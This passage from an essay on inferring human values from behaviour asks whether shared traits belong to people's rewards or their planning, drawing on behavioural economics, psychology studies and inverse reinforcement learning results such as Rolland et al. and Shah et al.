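The most famous findings about risk are similar. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, describes how people depart from the textbook rules for choosing between gambles, for example by giving extra weight to certainty. Kai Ruggeri also led *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020), which put 17 of the original questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries. The original results held up for 94% of the questions. That is strong support for a theory of how people in general choose, but it doesn't mean that everyone chooses that way. About 47% of the choices fit prospect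 theory and not the textbook theory, 44% fit both, and 9% fit neither. People also differed in a more recent replication, *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms* (2025), where 84% of participants avoided risk when they stood to gain and 56% took the risk when they stood to lose.

*Comparing experience and description based economic preferences across 11 countries*, by Anlló, Bavard and colleagues, offers a better candidate for shared cognition. In one task, participants learned by trial and error what each option was worth. In every country they judged an option partly by what it had appeared next to, so they could later choose a mediocre option over a better one because the mediocre one had first appeared beside something worse. In the other task, participants read the odds, and their choices differed more between countries. An earlier version of the study, *Outcome context-dependence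 is not WEIRD*, gives figures for this second task. Participants chose between one certain point and a chance of ten points. When the ten points were also certain, participants chose them 94% of the time. When the chance fell to one in four, they chose the gamble only 53% of the time, although it was still worth 2.5 points on average. Participants in all 11 countries were averse to risk, but to different degrees.

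So whether people share an attitude to risk depends partly on whether we mean its direction or its strength, and also on how researchers measure it. *The Global Variation in Risk and Time Preferences* (Becker, Borner and colleagues, 2026) combines the existing international data sets and finds broadly similar patterns, along with some systematic differences that depend on the measurement method.

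### The desire for status

Whether everybody wants status is disputed. Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015), in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, reviewed research from fields as different as anthropology and public health and concluded that everybody does. They define status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference a person gets from others. People with more status tend to have higher self-esteem and better health. People also monitor their status closely, prefer company in which they rank higher, and react strongly to threats to their position. The review found this in people of different cultures, ages, sexes and personalities.

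Critics including the psychologists Mark Leary and Kennon Sheldon have argued that the desire for status isn't a fundamental motive, and several standard lists of basic human motives leave it out. Studies have also found that money and power do surprisingly little for people's happiness. Anderson and colleagues reply that money and power are different from status. A supervisor who got the job through a relative has power over the staff but may not have their respect. This reply is reasonable, but it also makes the claim easier to defend, because it's much easier to find a person who doesn't care about being rich than one who doesn't care whether anybody respects them.

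Status-seeking may also be common because status helps people get other things they want. Anderson and colleagues point out that high-status people get more influence over decisions and better access to scarce resources. Somebody who wanted only food and safety would therefore have good reason to seek status, even without valuing it for its own sake. The shared behaviour would then come from shared circumstances, other wants and some competent planning. An analyst who leaves out those circumstances will wrongly attribute the behaviour to the planner or the reward.

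Survey data suggest that the desire for status is widespread but uneven. In *Fundamental social motives measured across forty-two cultures in two waves*, Pick, Ko and colleagues (2022) asked 15,915 people how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, with statements such as "It's important to me that others respect my rank or position". In the first wave, the average score for status was 4.60, a little above the midpoint, with a standard deviation of 1.16. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 30% of people fell below the midpoint. National averages ranged from 3.76 in Spain to 5.81 in Senegal.

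Concern for family was much more uniform. It averaged 5.66, and no country in the first wave averaged below 5. Under the criterion, these figures give more reason to treat love of one's family as a quirk of cognition than to treat ambition as one.

We shouldn't rely too heavily on the national figures. The researchers used convenience samples that included many students and online workers, and people may not like to admit that they care about status. The American average for status fell from 4.37 in the first wave to 3.70 in the second, conducted during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. It's at least as likely that the second wave reached a different mix of Americans as that Americans came to care less about status.

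Better samples wouldn't settle whether people share this desire, because the answer depends on how we describe it. Anderson and colleagues note that a sports team admires athletic ability, while a team of engineers doesn't particularly. An analyst who describes the desire as "wants to be good at sport" will find that people differ, and will put it in the reward. People are much more alike if the analyst describes it as "wants the respect of teammates", and the same behaviour then goes in the planner.

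The wording of the outcomes can matter even when people feel the same way. *Striving for superiority* reports an experiment in which 226 participants felt better when they alone had high status than when everyone had it. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo feel this way, and each gives 6 to being the most respected of the three and 0 to either of the others being the most respected. If the analyst's list of outcomes includes "I am the most respected", all three give it 6, and the criterion moves the whole desire into the planner. But if the analyst instead lists "Ana is the most respected", "Ben is the most respected" and "Cleo is the most respected", each outcome gets 6 from one person and 0 from the other two, so each averages 2. Subtracting 2 from every outcome doesn't change what anyone prefers, so the whole desire for status stays in the rewards.

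So the same three people, with the same feelings and choices, have either a shared quirk or three competing ambitions, depending on which list the analyst uses, and the criterion provides no basis for choosing a list.

### Pain and the people who don't mind it

This relabelling would also let the dislike of pain count as shared if people minded only their own pain. "Ana is in pain" would then matter only to Ana. But people will also pay to reduce other people's pain. In *The effect of uncertainty on pain decisions for self and others*, one member of each of 63 pairs could bid money to reduce pain, and bigger bids led to less pain. The average bid was 8.06 units for the bidder's own pain, 9.30 for a romantic partner's and 9.53 for a stranger's. Perhaps people bid generously because somebody was watching, but they still treat other people's pain as bad.

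The bids varied widely, with a standard deviation for one's own pain of 5.99 units, nearly three-quarters of the average. That figure may include variation in the same person's bids from one round to the next, so an analyst can't treat it as a pure measure of how much people differ.

Laboratory studies can also make people look more alike than they are by adjusting the stimulus to each person. In *The price of pain*, Slimani, Rainville and Roy (2018) designed an experiment in which three groups of 30 volunteers accept or refuse electric shocks to the ankle in return for $0 to $5. The shocks range from each volunteer's pain threshold to the most that volunteer will tolerate. *Subjective value then confidence in human ventromedial prefrontal cortex* explains that this kind of adjustment is necessary because people tolerate different amounts of current. The experimenters raised the intensity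 step by step for each participant and noted when the shock became noticeable, uncomfortable and unbearable. A given shock in the experiment was then meant to feel the same to everyone.

This is sensible if the aim is to study decisions about pain. It also means that how similar people seem in their aversion to shocks depends on how the analyst measures the shocks. People differ a lot in how much they mind a given electric current, but they may differ much less in how much they mind a given level of felt pain, partly because the experimenters have already adjusted for differences in sensitivity.

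There are also people to whom pain hardly matters. A very few are born unable to feel it, a condition called congenital insensitivity to pain, and they often injure themselves without noticing. People with pain asymbolia, a rare result of brain damage, can feel a pain and say how strong it is, but don't seem bothered by it. Many people with neither condition enjoy the burn of a chilli.

All of these people might willingly accept something that the rest of us would try to avoid, but they don't all count against a shared dislike of pain. Someone who can't feel pain might hate it as much as anyone else if they could feel it. The chilli eater may dislike the burn but like the meal, or may like the burn itself. Asymbolia looks more like a missing value, although one could also say that the patient no longer recognises a threat, which would make it a gap in cognition. An observer who sees only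 people's choices can't distinguish the person who can't feel pain from the person with asymbolia, because neither will give up anything to avoid it.

Dislike of pain is about as close to universal as human traits get, but it has exceptions and varies in strength. The criterion needs a rule for turning this variation into a single common part.

### How common is common enough?

People can share a value but hold it with different strengths. For example, the needle might have a reward of −3 for Ana, −6 for Ben and −9 for Cleo. If the common part is the average, −6 goes into the planner, which leaves rewards of +3 for Ana, 0 for Ben and −3 for Cleo. All three dislike pain, but Ana now appears to enjoy it, Ben appears not to care, and two-thirds of Cleo's dislike is treated as a quirk and only one-third as genuine. The criterion has split one value between the planner and the rewards, and where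 it splits depends on who else is in the sample.

The choice of rule matters even more when the sample includes exceptional people. Suppose we add Dan, who has asymbolia, to the original numbers. He values the tattoo at 5 and doesn't mind the needle, so the four pain terms are −6, −6, −6 and 0. For simplicity, the painless transfer stays at 2 for everyone. An analyst could reasonably take the common part to be the mean, the median, or only as much of the dislike as every person has.

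| Rule for the common part | Common part | Pain left in the rewards of Ana, Ben and Cleo | Pain left in Dan's reward | Who gets a tattoo from the helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −4.5 | −1.5 each | +4.5 | All four |
| Median | −6 | 0 each | +6 | All four |
| Only what everyone has | 0 | −6 each | 0 | Ana and Dan |

All three rules gave −6 without Dan. Adding him changes the strictest rule's result to 0, so the helper stops tattooing Ben and Cleo against their will. Ben and Cleo feel the same about needles as they did before, and they may never have met Dan, but including one unusual patient has reclassified everybody else's dislike of pain from a feature of cognition to a value. The mean and the median make Dan appear to love pain, when all we know about him is that pain makes no difference to him.

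The mean also gives strange results in large populations. Suppose a fraction f of people don't mind pain and everyone else gives it a reward of −6. The average is then −6(1 − f), and the dislike that remains in an ordinary person's reward is 6f. This makes the tattoo worth 4 − 6f to Cleo and 7 − 6f to Ben. These values fall below 2 only when f is greater than a third for Cleo and five-sixths for Ben, so the helper will respect each person's objection to pain only once more than that fraction of the population doesn't share it. With the median, the change is more abrupt, because the helper ignores the objection completely while most people share it and respects it in full as soon as most people don't.

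The strictest rule assigns only perfectly universal traits to the planner. It counts the dislike of pain as a value as long as one person like Dan exists, but it does the same for biases. A single person who never anchors on irrelevant numbers would make everyone else's anchoring a value. About 60% of participants in Ruggeri and colleagues' study showed no gain–loss asymmetry, so the rule would count that asymmetry as a value in the people who have it. Under this rule, hardly any of the known biases would belong to the planner.

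An analyst could use an intermediate rule that assigns a trait to the planner if the share of people who have it meets some threshold. This rule classifies both a bias and a value correctly only if the threshold is no higher than the share of people who have the bias and higher than the share who hold the value, so the bias must be more common than the value.

For the most basic values, the evidence points the other way. About 40% of people showed gain–loss asymmetry. If Pick and colleagues' scores for concern about family followed a bell curve, about 92% of people would be above the midpoint, and the share who dislike pain is presumably higher. These percentages aren't strictly comparable, because it's easier to agree that family matters than to display a particular inconsistency in a short test. A better test might find that nearly everyone has the bias. But no threshold could classify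 both the bias and the dislike of pain correctly unless the bias were more common, which seems unlikely.

### From one country to all mammals

All of this assumes that we know which people to compare. Armstrong and Mindermann's setup concerns a single person and does not specify whether the reference population should be that person's neighbours, the whole species or some larger group.

Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, look at the largest of these groups, mammals. They suggest that what we call human values is a mixture of values we share with other mammals, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural history. For the mammalian part, they use seven emotional systems that the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and the psychotherapist Lucy Biven describe as common to mammals: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. The care system, for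 example, makes animals look after their young, and the panic system is active when a young animal cries for a missing parent.

Sarma and Hay want to give machines that learn human values by watching people a better initial guess about what those values are. A better guess would let a machine learn from fewer examples and make fewer harmful mistakes while learning. One such mistake would be a domestic robot cooking the family pet because it understands nutrition but not affection. They don't claim that mammalian values *are* human values, and they describe the division into three parts as informal.

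Their division is the reverse of the one the invariance criterion makes. They treat what mammals have in common as value, and what sets human beings apart as largely cognition and culture. They quote Panksepp's observation that species have diverged more in their higher mental abilities than in the older parts of the brain that produce emotion. If that's right, applying the criterion to people and other mammals gives almost exactly the wrong answer. Fear, parental care and grief at separation are common to all mammals, so the criterion assigns them to the planner. The ability to do algebra varies enormously, so the criterion assigns it to the reward and wrongly concludes that dogs don't do algebra because they lack interest in it.

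The criterion requires a single planner, so an advocate could fairly object that it was never meant for comparing people with dogs. But then somebody has to know who shares a planner before the comparison starts. People's planners aren't identical either, and Falk and colleagues' results on maths and patience suggest that the problem arises, on a smaller scale, within any country.

Simply reversing the criterion doesn't work either, because a trait that all mammals share is old but not necessarily a value. Rats and pigeons also prefer a smaller reward now to a larger one later, and all mammals learn from rewards and punishments. These are features of how animals learn and choose, and they're at least as old and widespread as some of the emotions on Panksepp and Biven's list.

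Sarma and Hay propose testing their idea, once the technology is good enough, by inferring goals from large collections of videos and comparing the results across humans, other mammals, non-mammals and different cultures. But inferring goals from a video of a dog requires an assumption about how dogs plan. If researchers assume that dogs plan better than they do, they will interpret a dog's mistakes as evidence of what it values, and the differences they find between species will partly reflect their own assumptions.

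Narrowing the reference population also changes what an analyst attributes to the planner and what to the reward. If nobody in a community eats pork, an analyst who looks only at that community will attribute the avoidance to the planner, because it is universal there. An analyst who compares the same people with the rest of the world will attribute it to the reward, even though neither analyst has learned anything new about why they avoid pork.

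In Pick and colleagues' first wave, the Senegalese sample's desire for status averaged 5.81, with a standard deviation of 0.84. If the scores were roughly bell-shaped, only about 2% of participants were below the midpoint of the scale. In Spain the average was 3.76 and the standard deviation 1.28, which would put more than half below it. An analyst who had only the Senegalese sample would find that almost everyone wants status and would classify the desire as part of how people think, while one who had only the Spanish sample would find that people differ and would classify status as something that some of them value. A participant who scored 5 would therefore have the same desire classified differently depending on which sample the analyst used.

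Narrowing the population matters much less for patience and risk. Patience would vary in almost any country, because only 13.5% of its variation lies between countries. The standard deviation within a typical country is about 93% of the worldwide figure.

Patterns within a country can differ from patterns between countries. *The Cultural Geography of Choice*, a summary of Becker and colleagues' chapter, notes that richer people within a country are often more willing to take risks, while richer countries are often less willing on average. An analyst who subtracts each country's average will therefore link wealth with a taste for risk, while one who compares only national averages will find the opposite.

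Geneticists have dealt with a similar problem for a long time. The heritability of a trait is the share of its variation in a population that comes from genetic differences:

heritability = genetic variance / total variance

Heritability measures how much of the variation in a trait within a population comes from genetic differences, not how much genes have to do with the trait itself. Genes are almost entirely responsible for people having two legs. But when people differ in their number of legs, the cause is usually an accident or an operation, so the heritability of leg number is close to zero. If everybody had exactly two legs, the genetic variance and the total variance would both be zero, and their ratio, the heritability, would be undefined. Heritability also changes with the population. If every child grew up in the same conditions, the environment would cause less of the variation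 in height, and the heritability of height would go up without any change in anybody's genes.

A shared value disappears from comparisons between people for the same reason. Adding the same number to everybody's reward doesn't change how much the rewards vary:

variance of (Dᵢ + S) = variance of Dᵢ

In the original example, Ana gets a tattoo and Ben and Cleo don't, only because she likes tattoos more. Pain explains none of that difference, but if the needle didn't hurt, Ben and Cleo would get tattoos too. Concluding from the comparison that they don't want to avoid pain would be like concluding that genes have nothing to do with legs because genes explain little of the variation in how many legs people have.

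## Comparing people who want the same things but think differently

Comparing people can reveal a value they share if they differ in some other way. Suppose Ana knows that a pan handle is hot and Ben doesn't. Ana reaches for a glove, and Ben burns his hand. If they dislike burns equally, the difference in their actions must come from what they know, and Ana's choice is the better guide to what both of them want. This reasoning reverses the invariance criterion by assigning what people have in common to the reward and what differs between them to the planner.

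Applying the reversed rule to everything would lead to the opposite mistakes from those the criterion produces, such as treating anchoring as something everybody wants. So most researchers who use the rule choose a setting where people plausibly want the same thing, then look for people who differ in patience, knowledge or circumstances.

### Economists who ruled out differences in taste

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, argued that economists should treat tastes as stable over time and much the same for everyone. They proposed explaining almost all differences in behavior by looking for differences in prices, income or skill.

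To make this plausible, Stigler and Becker changed what tastes are about. In their account, people want "music appreciation" rather than concert tickets. They produce it out of time and skill, and listening to music builds the skill. Suppose a unit of appreciation is worth 2 to both Ana and Ben, and an hour of listening gives Ana 3 units but gives Ben, who has had less practice, only 1. Both could spend the hour on something else worth 4. Ana listens, because 6 is more than 4, and Ben doesn't, because 2 is less. Under the invariance criterion, we would conclude that Ana likes music more. According to Stigler and Becker, Ben likes it just as much but isn't as good at listening to it.

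Stigler and Becker explain heroin addiction in a similar way. The user wants euphoria, but each dose makes later euphoria harder to produce. If the user's demand for euphoria doesn't fall much as it gets harder to produce, the user takes more and more heroin and gets less and less euphoria, even though their tastes never change. Stigler and Becker also think that older people may keep to their customs because they have fewer years left to benefit from learning new ones, so young people who want exactly the same things can have more reason to change.

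Stigler and Becker admit that their thesis "does not permit of direct proof". They defend it as a more useful way to do economics, because anyone can explain any behaviour by saying that tastes differ, which ends the investigation. This is a fair complaint, but skill can be just as convenient an explanation. An hour of music is worth 6 to Ana, who could be getting 3 units worth 2 each or 1 unit worth 6. We can't tell which from the number of hours she spends listening. Stigler and Becker prefer the first answer because it keeps the value of a unit the same for everybody.

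They even apply the thesis to patience. If preferences are stable, they say, people don't discount the future at all, so the differences in patience that surveys find would have to come from something else, such as income. Most economists assume that people do discount the future, and to different degrees. Such differences are useful because two people with different discount rates can reveal a reward that neither would reveal alone.

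### Two savers and one reward

Suppose Ana and Cleo can each take some money now or invest it for a year. Taking it now brings *a* more reward this year than investing does, and investing brings *b* more next year. Each person multiplies next year's reward by a discount factor, γ. They also choose noisily, and the logarithm of their odds of taking the money (the log-odds) is

a − γb

Cleo has a γ of 0.5 and log-odds of 1, so Cleo takes the money about 2.7 times as often as investing it. Ana has a γ of 0.9 and log-odds of −1, so Ana invests the money about 2.7 times as often as taking it.

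An observer who watches only Cleo learns that a = 1 + 0.5b. Cleo might get 1 from having the money now and nothing from investing, or 3.5 now and 5 from investing, or 6 and 10. There is a whole line of answers, and Ana's choices alone would leave another line. But if the two of them share the same a and b, both equations have to hold:

a − 0.5b = 1
a − 0.9b = −1

Subtracting the second from the first gives 0.4b = 2, so b is 5 and a is 3.5.

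Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the general condition for this to work. Their agents face long sequences of choices and are noisily optimal, meaning that they maximise discounted reward plus a bonus for varying their actions. For a single agent, they start from an earlier result. The observer can pick any number v(s) as the value of being in each state s, and exactly one reward function will then fit the agent's behaviour. With the noise level set to 1, it is

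r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

Here a is an action, π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes it in state s, and E[v(s′)] is the average value of the next state. The observer sees the actions but not the values, so observing one agent leaves one number undetermined for each state.

A second agent with the same reward function but a different discount factor or environment has different values. The formula must still produce the same r for both agents, which gives one equation for each action in each state. The unknowns are the agents' values, one per state for each agent, so |S| states give 2|S| unknowns. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is fixed up to a constant if and only if the matrix of coefficients in these equations has rank 2|S| − 1. The rank is the number of independent equations, and when it is one less than the number of unknowns, only the harmless constant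 is left undetermined.

The condition held in all 100 randomly generated cases tested. Each case had 18 states and 5 actions, which gives 90 equations in 36 unknowns, and the rank was always the required 35.

When two agents share an environment and differ only in patience (their discount factor), whether comparing them can reveal their shared reward depends on how much their actions affect what happens next. If their actions don't affect the future, patient and impatient agents will choose alike, and comparing them is useless. In a simulated grid of 100 squares, where each move leads to a different square, a difference in discount factors was enough to recover the reward.

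However, some rewards stay hidden no matter how many people the observer watches. If everyone is happier when the sun shines, for example, their choices never reveal it, because nobody can change the weather. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward can't be fully identified if any part of the environment changes entirely by itself, as the weather does. This often doesn't matter for predicting behaviour, though it would if someone found a way to control the weather. In a simulated grid with wind, watching agents under four different wind patterns was enough to work out the best behaviour under new patterns, although the reward was still partly unknown.

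An extra assumption about the reward can make it identifiable. In one simulation by Rolland and colleagues, a company decides how much to invest while its productivity drifts up and down by itself. The rank was 552, short of the 799 needed to identify the reward. They then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, remaining capital and new investment), which let the observer recover it exactly.

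### What the observer has to know already

The answer for Ana and Cleo also assumes that the observer knows both discount factors and knows that the two people share a and b and choose by the same rule with the same amount of noise. Here is what happens to the answer if one of these assumptions is wrong and the choices stay the same.

| What is actually true | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the observer assumed | 3.5 | 5 |
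| Ana's discount factor is 0.7 | 6 | 10 |
| Ana's choices are twice as noisy as Cleo's | 4.75 | 7.5 |
| Cleo gets 2 more than Ana from having the money now | 1 for Cleo, −1 for Ana | 0 |
| Both have a quirk that adds 2 to whatever they can have now | 1.5 | 5 |

In the fourth row, Ana and Cleo differ because of their tastes, not their patience. Neither gets anything from investing next year. An observer who assumes they want the same things will report a future reward of 5 that doesn't exist.

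The fifth row is the shift again, and comparing Ana and Cleo can't reveal it. The rank condition doesn't help, since it only determines which reward function fits planners the observer already knows. So the reversed design keeps a shared value out of the planner by assumption.

Small errors can also matter a lot when people think too similarly. In this example, b is the difference in log-odds divided by the difference in discount factors. If the observer's estimate of the difference in log-odds is off by 0.1, b is off by 0.25. If Ana's discount factor had been 0.52, the same error would have changed b by 5.

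Econometricians often have to make assumptions of this kind. In their survey of the field, Rawat and Rust explain that choices alone can't determine rewards, beliefs and discount factors, because there are too many unknowns. In a problem with 10 states and 3 actions, a complete record of someone's choice probabilities contains 20 independent numbers, but the observer wants to learn 30 rewards, 270 independent probabilities for the person's beliefs about what each action leads to, and a discount factor.

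To infer rewards from choices, economists often take the discount factor as known and assume that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, which they call rational expectations. They may also fix the reward of one action in every state. For example, a recent study of people who read serialised fiction sets the reward for quitting to zero. If quitting actually has a different reward, the model can fit the readers' choices perfectly and still get their rewards wrong.

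The observer can relax some of these assumptions. Rawat and Rust mention work by Yao and colleagues showing that experts with different planning horizons can reveal their discount factors as well as their rewards. The observer would not need to know in advance how patient Ana and Cleo are, but would still have to assume they share a reward.

Researchers can also assume the reward and infer the beliefs. Rust and three colleagues did this with professional tennis players. They assumed that a server gets 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it, and inferred players' beliefs about their chances from the direction of their serves. They concluded that distorted beliefs caused suboptimal serving. This seems reasonable, since professionals have strong reasons to want to win. But a player who also enjoyed hitting spectacular serves would be hard to tell apart from one who overestimated how often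 those serves worked.

Rawat and Rust describe the assumptions as strong and hard to verify, and say there has been relatively little work on people who plan imperfectly. That is a serious limitation here because the design depends on describing how people's planning differs.

### The same person in different company

Other people are part of each person's environment, so changing someone's companions can play the same role as changing the discount factor. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, use this to separate what people want for themselves from how much they care about others. In their model, each person has an intrinsic reward, rᵢ, and a level of altruism, λᵢ, and acts on

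Rᵢ = rᵢ + λᵢ × (the average intrinsic reward of the others in the group)

Someone with a λ of 0 is selfish, someone with a λ of 1 cares as much about the others' average reward as about their own, and someone with a negative λ wants the others to do badly.

A simplified example shows why one group isn't enough. Suppose Ana can give up the stove, at a cost of c, to let somebody else cook. Cooking is worth 4 to Ben and 2 to Cleo. Ana's log-odds of giving up the stove are 1 when Ben is there and 0 when Cleo is, so

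−c + 4λ = 1
−c + 2λ = 0

This gives λ = 0.5 and c = 1. Ana's choices with Ben alone would fit equally well if she were selfless and badly needed the stove, with λ = 1 and c = 3.

In the full problem, the observer doesn't know what cooking is worth to Ben and Cleo either. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that watching every agent in two groups is still enough to identify everyone's altruism exactly and their intrinsic rewards up to a constant, if a rank condition like that of Rolland and colleagues holds for each pair of groups.

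They tested this on simulated agents in random three-player games, measuring errors on a scale where 1 is as bad as guessing. Their best method had an error of 0.024 for altruism with data from several groups, and 0.352 with the same amount of data from only one group. A second method improved much less, from 0.059 with one group to 0.040 with several, so the benefit of extra groups depends partly on how the observer analyses them.

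Another test used a simulated kitchen with three mildly antisocial cooks, two of whom worked each shift. The researchers inferred what each cook wanted, then replaced one of them with an artificial partner whose altruism they could adjust. When the method used data from all three pairs of cooks, making the partner more altruistic reliably made the remaining cook better off. With a competing method that used data from a single pair, making the partner more altruistic didn't help the cook and sometimes did harm, because the partner was acting on a wrong estimate of what the cook wanted.

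This method requires each person's own reward and altruism to stay the same from one group to the next, but Ana, Ben and Cleo don't have to want the same things. If Ana is fonder of Cleo than of Ben, the stove might have a reward of −3, with a λ of 1 towards Ben and 1.5 towards Cleo, and the choices would be the same as before. Villin and Dimitrakakis also assume that the agents know one another's intrinsic rewards and all choose equally noisily. These conditions are easy to arrange in a simulation but much harder to guarantee in a real kitchen.

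The method may also fail to separate values from cognition. Caring about other people is one of the things people want, so λ is arguably part of the reward. A hostile cook's behaviour doesn't show that the hostility was an error, though replacing it with kindness may be an excellent idea.

### What pharmacists buy for a headache

The most practical way to use this design with real people is to compare experts with everybody else. In 2013, the pharmacy chain CVS sold 100 Bayer aspirin tablets online for $6.29 and 100 of its own, with the same dose of the same active ingredient, for $1.99. People who pay the extra might get something for it, such as reassurance, or they might be making a mistake. Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues tried to find out which by looking at what people who know about medicine buy for themselves (*Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?*, 2015).

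Researchers combined records of more than 77 million shopping trips by American households with surveys of the shoppers' jobs and knowledge. The average respondent correctly identified the active ingredients of well-known headache remedies 59% of the time, compared with 89% for pharmacists. Pharmacists chose national brands about 9% of the time, while the average shopper chose them 26% of the time.

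Bronnenberg and colleagues' model compares what a shopper thinks the brand is worth with what it is really worth to that shopper. Suppose Ben thinks the Bayer name is worth an extra $5. Bayer costs $4.30 more than the shop's own tablets, so he buys Bayer. If the name is really worth only $1 to him, he would be $3.30 better off with the shop's own tablets. To estimate the real value, the researchers look at experts. Their key assumption is that the brand has the same true value for informed and uninformed shoppers.

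They found a similar pattern among chefs, who bought store brands of salt, sugar and baking soda 77% of the time, compared with 60% for the average shopper. But the pattern was much weaker for other groceries. Across 241 kinds of food and drink, being a chef lowered the chance of buying a national brand by only 2% on average, and for 93 of them chefs were more likely to buy the national brand.

Bronnenberg and colleagues take this to mean that misinformation explains much of what people pay for branded medicine but little of what they pay for most branded food. The conclusion about food is less well supported. If chefs and everyone else overrate a brand of biscuits equally, comparing them will show no difference, and their shared mistake will look like a real preference.

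A related method uses people who choose consistently in place of experts. In *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, Jacob Goldin and Daniel Reck (2020) study decisions that depend on how the options are presented. For example, whether employees join a pension plan can depend on whether their employer enrols them automatically. Suppose 80% of employees are in the plan when enrolment is automatic and 40% when they have to sign up. If nobody deliberately does the opposite of the default, 40% join either way, 20% stay out either way, and the other 40% follow the default. Of the 60% whom the default doesn't affect, two-thirds want to join.

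This doesn't assume that all employees want the same thing. But to conclude that two-thirds of *all* employees want to join, we'd have to assume that those who follow the default have the same mix of preferences as those who don't. Otherwise we can conclude only that the share is between 40% and 80%. The assumption could easily be false, because people who care a lot about their pension are probably more likely to override a default they dislike.

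### Do experts have the same tastes?

Pharmacists might differ from other shoppers in what they want as well as what they know. Suppose one shopper in six enjoys using a familiar brand, no pharmacist does, and the two groups are otherwise alike. This difference in taste would explain the whole gap between 26% and 9% without anyone making a mistake.

To test this possibility, Bronnenberg and colleagues compared people who shopped at the same chain, in the same area and during the same three months, and allowed for income and other characteristics. They also compared doctors and nurses with lawyers, who are well educated but have no special knowledge of medicine. Lawyers bought fewer store-brand headache remedies than either group. Better-informed shoppers didn't seem to have unusual tastes in features the researchers could measure, such as tablet shape. Among people who could identify all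 the ingredients and firmly believed that store brands were just as safe, having a medical job made little further difference.

Another test is whether experts also buy cheaper versions of products outside their field. Working in health care didn't predict buying cheaper salt and sugar. It should have if health workers were simply thriftier, so this is good evidence that knowledge matters. The result for chefs is harder to interpret, because they bought more store-brand headache remedies as well as more store-brand salt. Bronnenberg and colleagues suggest that some of what chefs know may apply to medicine too, but chefs could also be less fond of brands in general.

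The researchers expect any remaining difference in tastes to make them underestimate the effect of knowledge, because doctors probably care more than most people about getting high-quality medicine. That may be true of quality, but other tastes could make them overestimate the effect. For example, a pharmacist who tells customers that the two aspirins are the same may be embarrassed to buy the expensive one.

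A difference in knowledge can change how well a product works for someone. Believing in a brand can make a painkiller more effective through the placebo effect. If the Bayer name relieves Ben's headache but does nothing for a pharmacist, both may be choosing correctly, and teaching Ben about active ingredients would make the painkiller work less well for him. Bronnenberg and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't account for this case.

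The assumption of shared tastes gets harder to defend as the decisions become more important. Most people probably want the same thing from an aspirin, but Bronnenberg and colleagues liken their approach to a 1996 study by Bartels of how information affects voting. Two voters of the same age and income might disagree about a policy even if both knew everything about it. If the better informed voter is also more religious, it would be a mistake to treat that person's vote as the other's true preference.

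Careful controls can make it less likely that different tastes explain the gap between pharmacists and other shoppers, but they can't show that the dislike of headaches both groups share is a value. The study counts pain relief as a benefit because its authors assumed, as nearly anyone would, that people are right to want it.

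## Changing tasks, payoffs and circumstances for the same person

Comparing pharmacists with other shoppers works only if both groups want the same things from a painkiller, and it's hard to be sure they do. Studying one person in several situations mostly avoids this problem, because a person's tastes presumably change little from one day to the next. A researcher can pay the person more, give them a different task, numb their skin or reword the question, and see which choices change.

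These experiments can measure things about Ben that no comparison with Ana and Cleo would reveal. But some of his behaviour will stay the same throughout, and researchers disagree about whether to call that part his values or his way of thinking.

### Learning the planner from known payoffs

An observer who knows what a person wants and what the person does can work out a planner that connects the two. If the person plans the same way in other tasks, the observer can use that planner to infer the person's rewards in those tasks.

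Shah and colleagues tested this idea on 12 simulated people who moved around grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a reward or a penalty. One simulated person planned perfectly. Five had biases:

- The naive discounter gave too much weight to immediate rewards and fell for temptations along the way.
- The sophisticated discounter had the same weakness but foresaw it and took detours.
- The myopic planner saw only nearby rewards.
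- The overconfident planner overestimated the chance that a move would succeed.
- The underconfident planner underestimated that chance.

The other six were noisy versions of these.

Shah and colleagues tested a method for each of their two assumptions. The method that assumes known rewards learned the planner from 7,000 grids, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. The method that assumes near-optimal planning started with a planner that imitated perfect planning, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the behaviour.

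Both methods used a value iteration network as the planner. Value iteration is a standard planning algorithm that repeatedly updates the value of each square from the values of its neighbours, so that a prize gradually affects the values of squares farther away. The network imitates ten rounds of this, with adjustable weights that can represent a bias. The observer can also use it in reverse, by holding the weights fixed and adjusting the rewards until the network's moves match the person's.

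The researchers scored each inferred reward function by giving it to a perfect planner and measuring how much of the available true reward the planner collected. These are the average scores for all 12 simulated people.

| What the observer assumed | Share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| The person plans perfectly | 67.0% |
| The person is noisy but has no systematic bias | 79.7% |
| The person plans almost optimally, and the observer learns the rest | 86.4% |
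| The observer knows the rewards in some tasks | 89.5% |
| Only that the person plans in the same way in similar tasks | 2.6% |

The last row is what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. The observer in that row was the best at predicting behaviour. In new grids it correctly predicted 72% of the perfect planner's moves, compared with 62% for the observer who knew some of the rewards. So a model can predict people's behaviour well and still be almost useless as a guide to what they want.

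Knowing some of the rewards raised the score by only about 10 percentage points over the common assumption that people are noisy but unbiased. One reason is that the network was an imperfect planner. For the simulated person who planned perfectly, replacing the network with an exact planner raised the score from 86.9% to 98.1%. The exact planner also beat the network on all five biased people without noise, even though it ignored their biases, but it scored only about 9% on two of the noisy ones. On these grids, an observer who correctly identifies the best square can also do well despite misunderstanding a lot else about the person. Rohin Shah told Daniel Filan in a 2020 interview for the podcast AXRP that he had expected knowing some rewards to help considerably more than assuming near-optimal planning, but the difference was about three points.

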